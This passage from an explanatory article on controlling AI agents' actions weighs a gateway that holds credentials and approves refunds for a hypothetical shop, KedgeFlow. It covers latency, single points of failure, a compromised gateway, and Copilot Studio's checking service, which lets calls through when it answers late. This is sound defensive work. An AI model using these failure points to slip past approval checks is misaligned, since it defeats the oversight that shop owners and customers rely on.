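A gateway adds network trips to every call. In KedgeFlow, the gateway has to claim the allowance, obtain a credential, authorise the dispatch and record the outcome. He and Yu give no measurements for KedgeFlow, but if each step took 5 milliseconds, for example, a refund would take 20 milliseconds longer, which no customer would notice. Human approval could take much longer, since a manager may need an hour to answer. The shop should therefore reserve it for unusual refunds and let the policy approve the rest.

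OBPE makes no extra model calls, while the reviewing model in the same study needed 930. Millstone and colleagues did not measure the delay that OBPE itself adds.

Separating an agent from its credentials need not make it slow. When Anthropic moved its agents' control program out of the container, the typical wait for the first piece of a reply fell by about 60%. The improvement came from starting containers only when an agent needed one, not from the vault.

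### A single point of failure

If KedgeFlow's database or credential service is down, the gateway refuses new actions, so the whole shop depends on a few components. The usual remedy, running a policy engine next to each agent, does not work here because gateways without a shared database might accept the same grant twice. The shop could use separate databases for refunds and warehouse orders, so that a failure in one database stops only that kind of work, as long as each allowance belongs to only one database.

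The gateway is also an attractive target, as the LiteLLM flaws showed. GitHub concedes in its documentation that if the firewall, the gateway or the system that isolates the containers fails, the protections that depend on them may fail too. An attacker who took over KedgeFlow's gateway could use its credentials without any grant. Limits at the payment provider are still useful because they apply to the gateway as well as to the agent.

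### Agents inside other companies' software

A customer's gateway cannot control calls that never reach it. The Hacker News gives the example of an agent inside Salesforce that reads customer records and comments on support cases, all within Salesforce and under Salesforce's own permissions. It says that most agents work this way and that those companies host themselves are the slowest-growing group. The article argues for products that monitor such agents, so its estimate of their share deserves some caution, but its technical point is correct.

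The customer then depends on the controls the host provides. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, a company can connect its own checking service. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, the agent sends this service each proposed tool call, with its inputs and the recent conversation, and waits for an answer. This lets the shop apply its $100 ceiling to an agent it does not host, unless it is what Microsoft calls a classic agent, which skips the check.

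If the shop's checking service doesn't reply within one second, the call goes ahead by default, so a $60,000 refund could pass because the service was slow. An administrator can choose to block the agent instead when the service is late or returns an error. The shop should do this for any agent that can issue refunds, then test the setting by switching the service off. Even then, the shop can only veto calls, because the credentials remain in Microsoft's system, so it should also limit what the agent's account can do at the payment provider.
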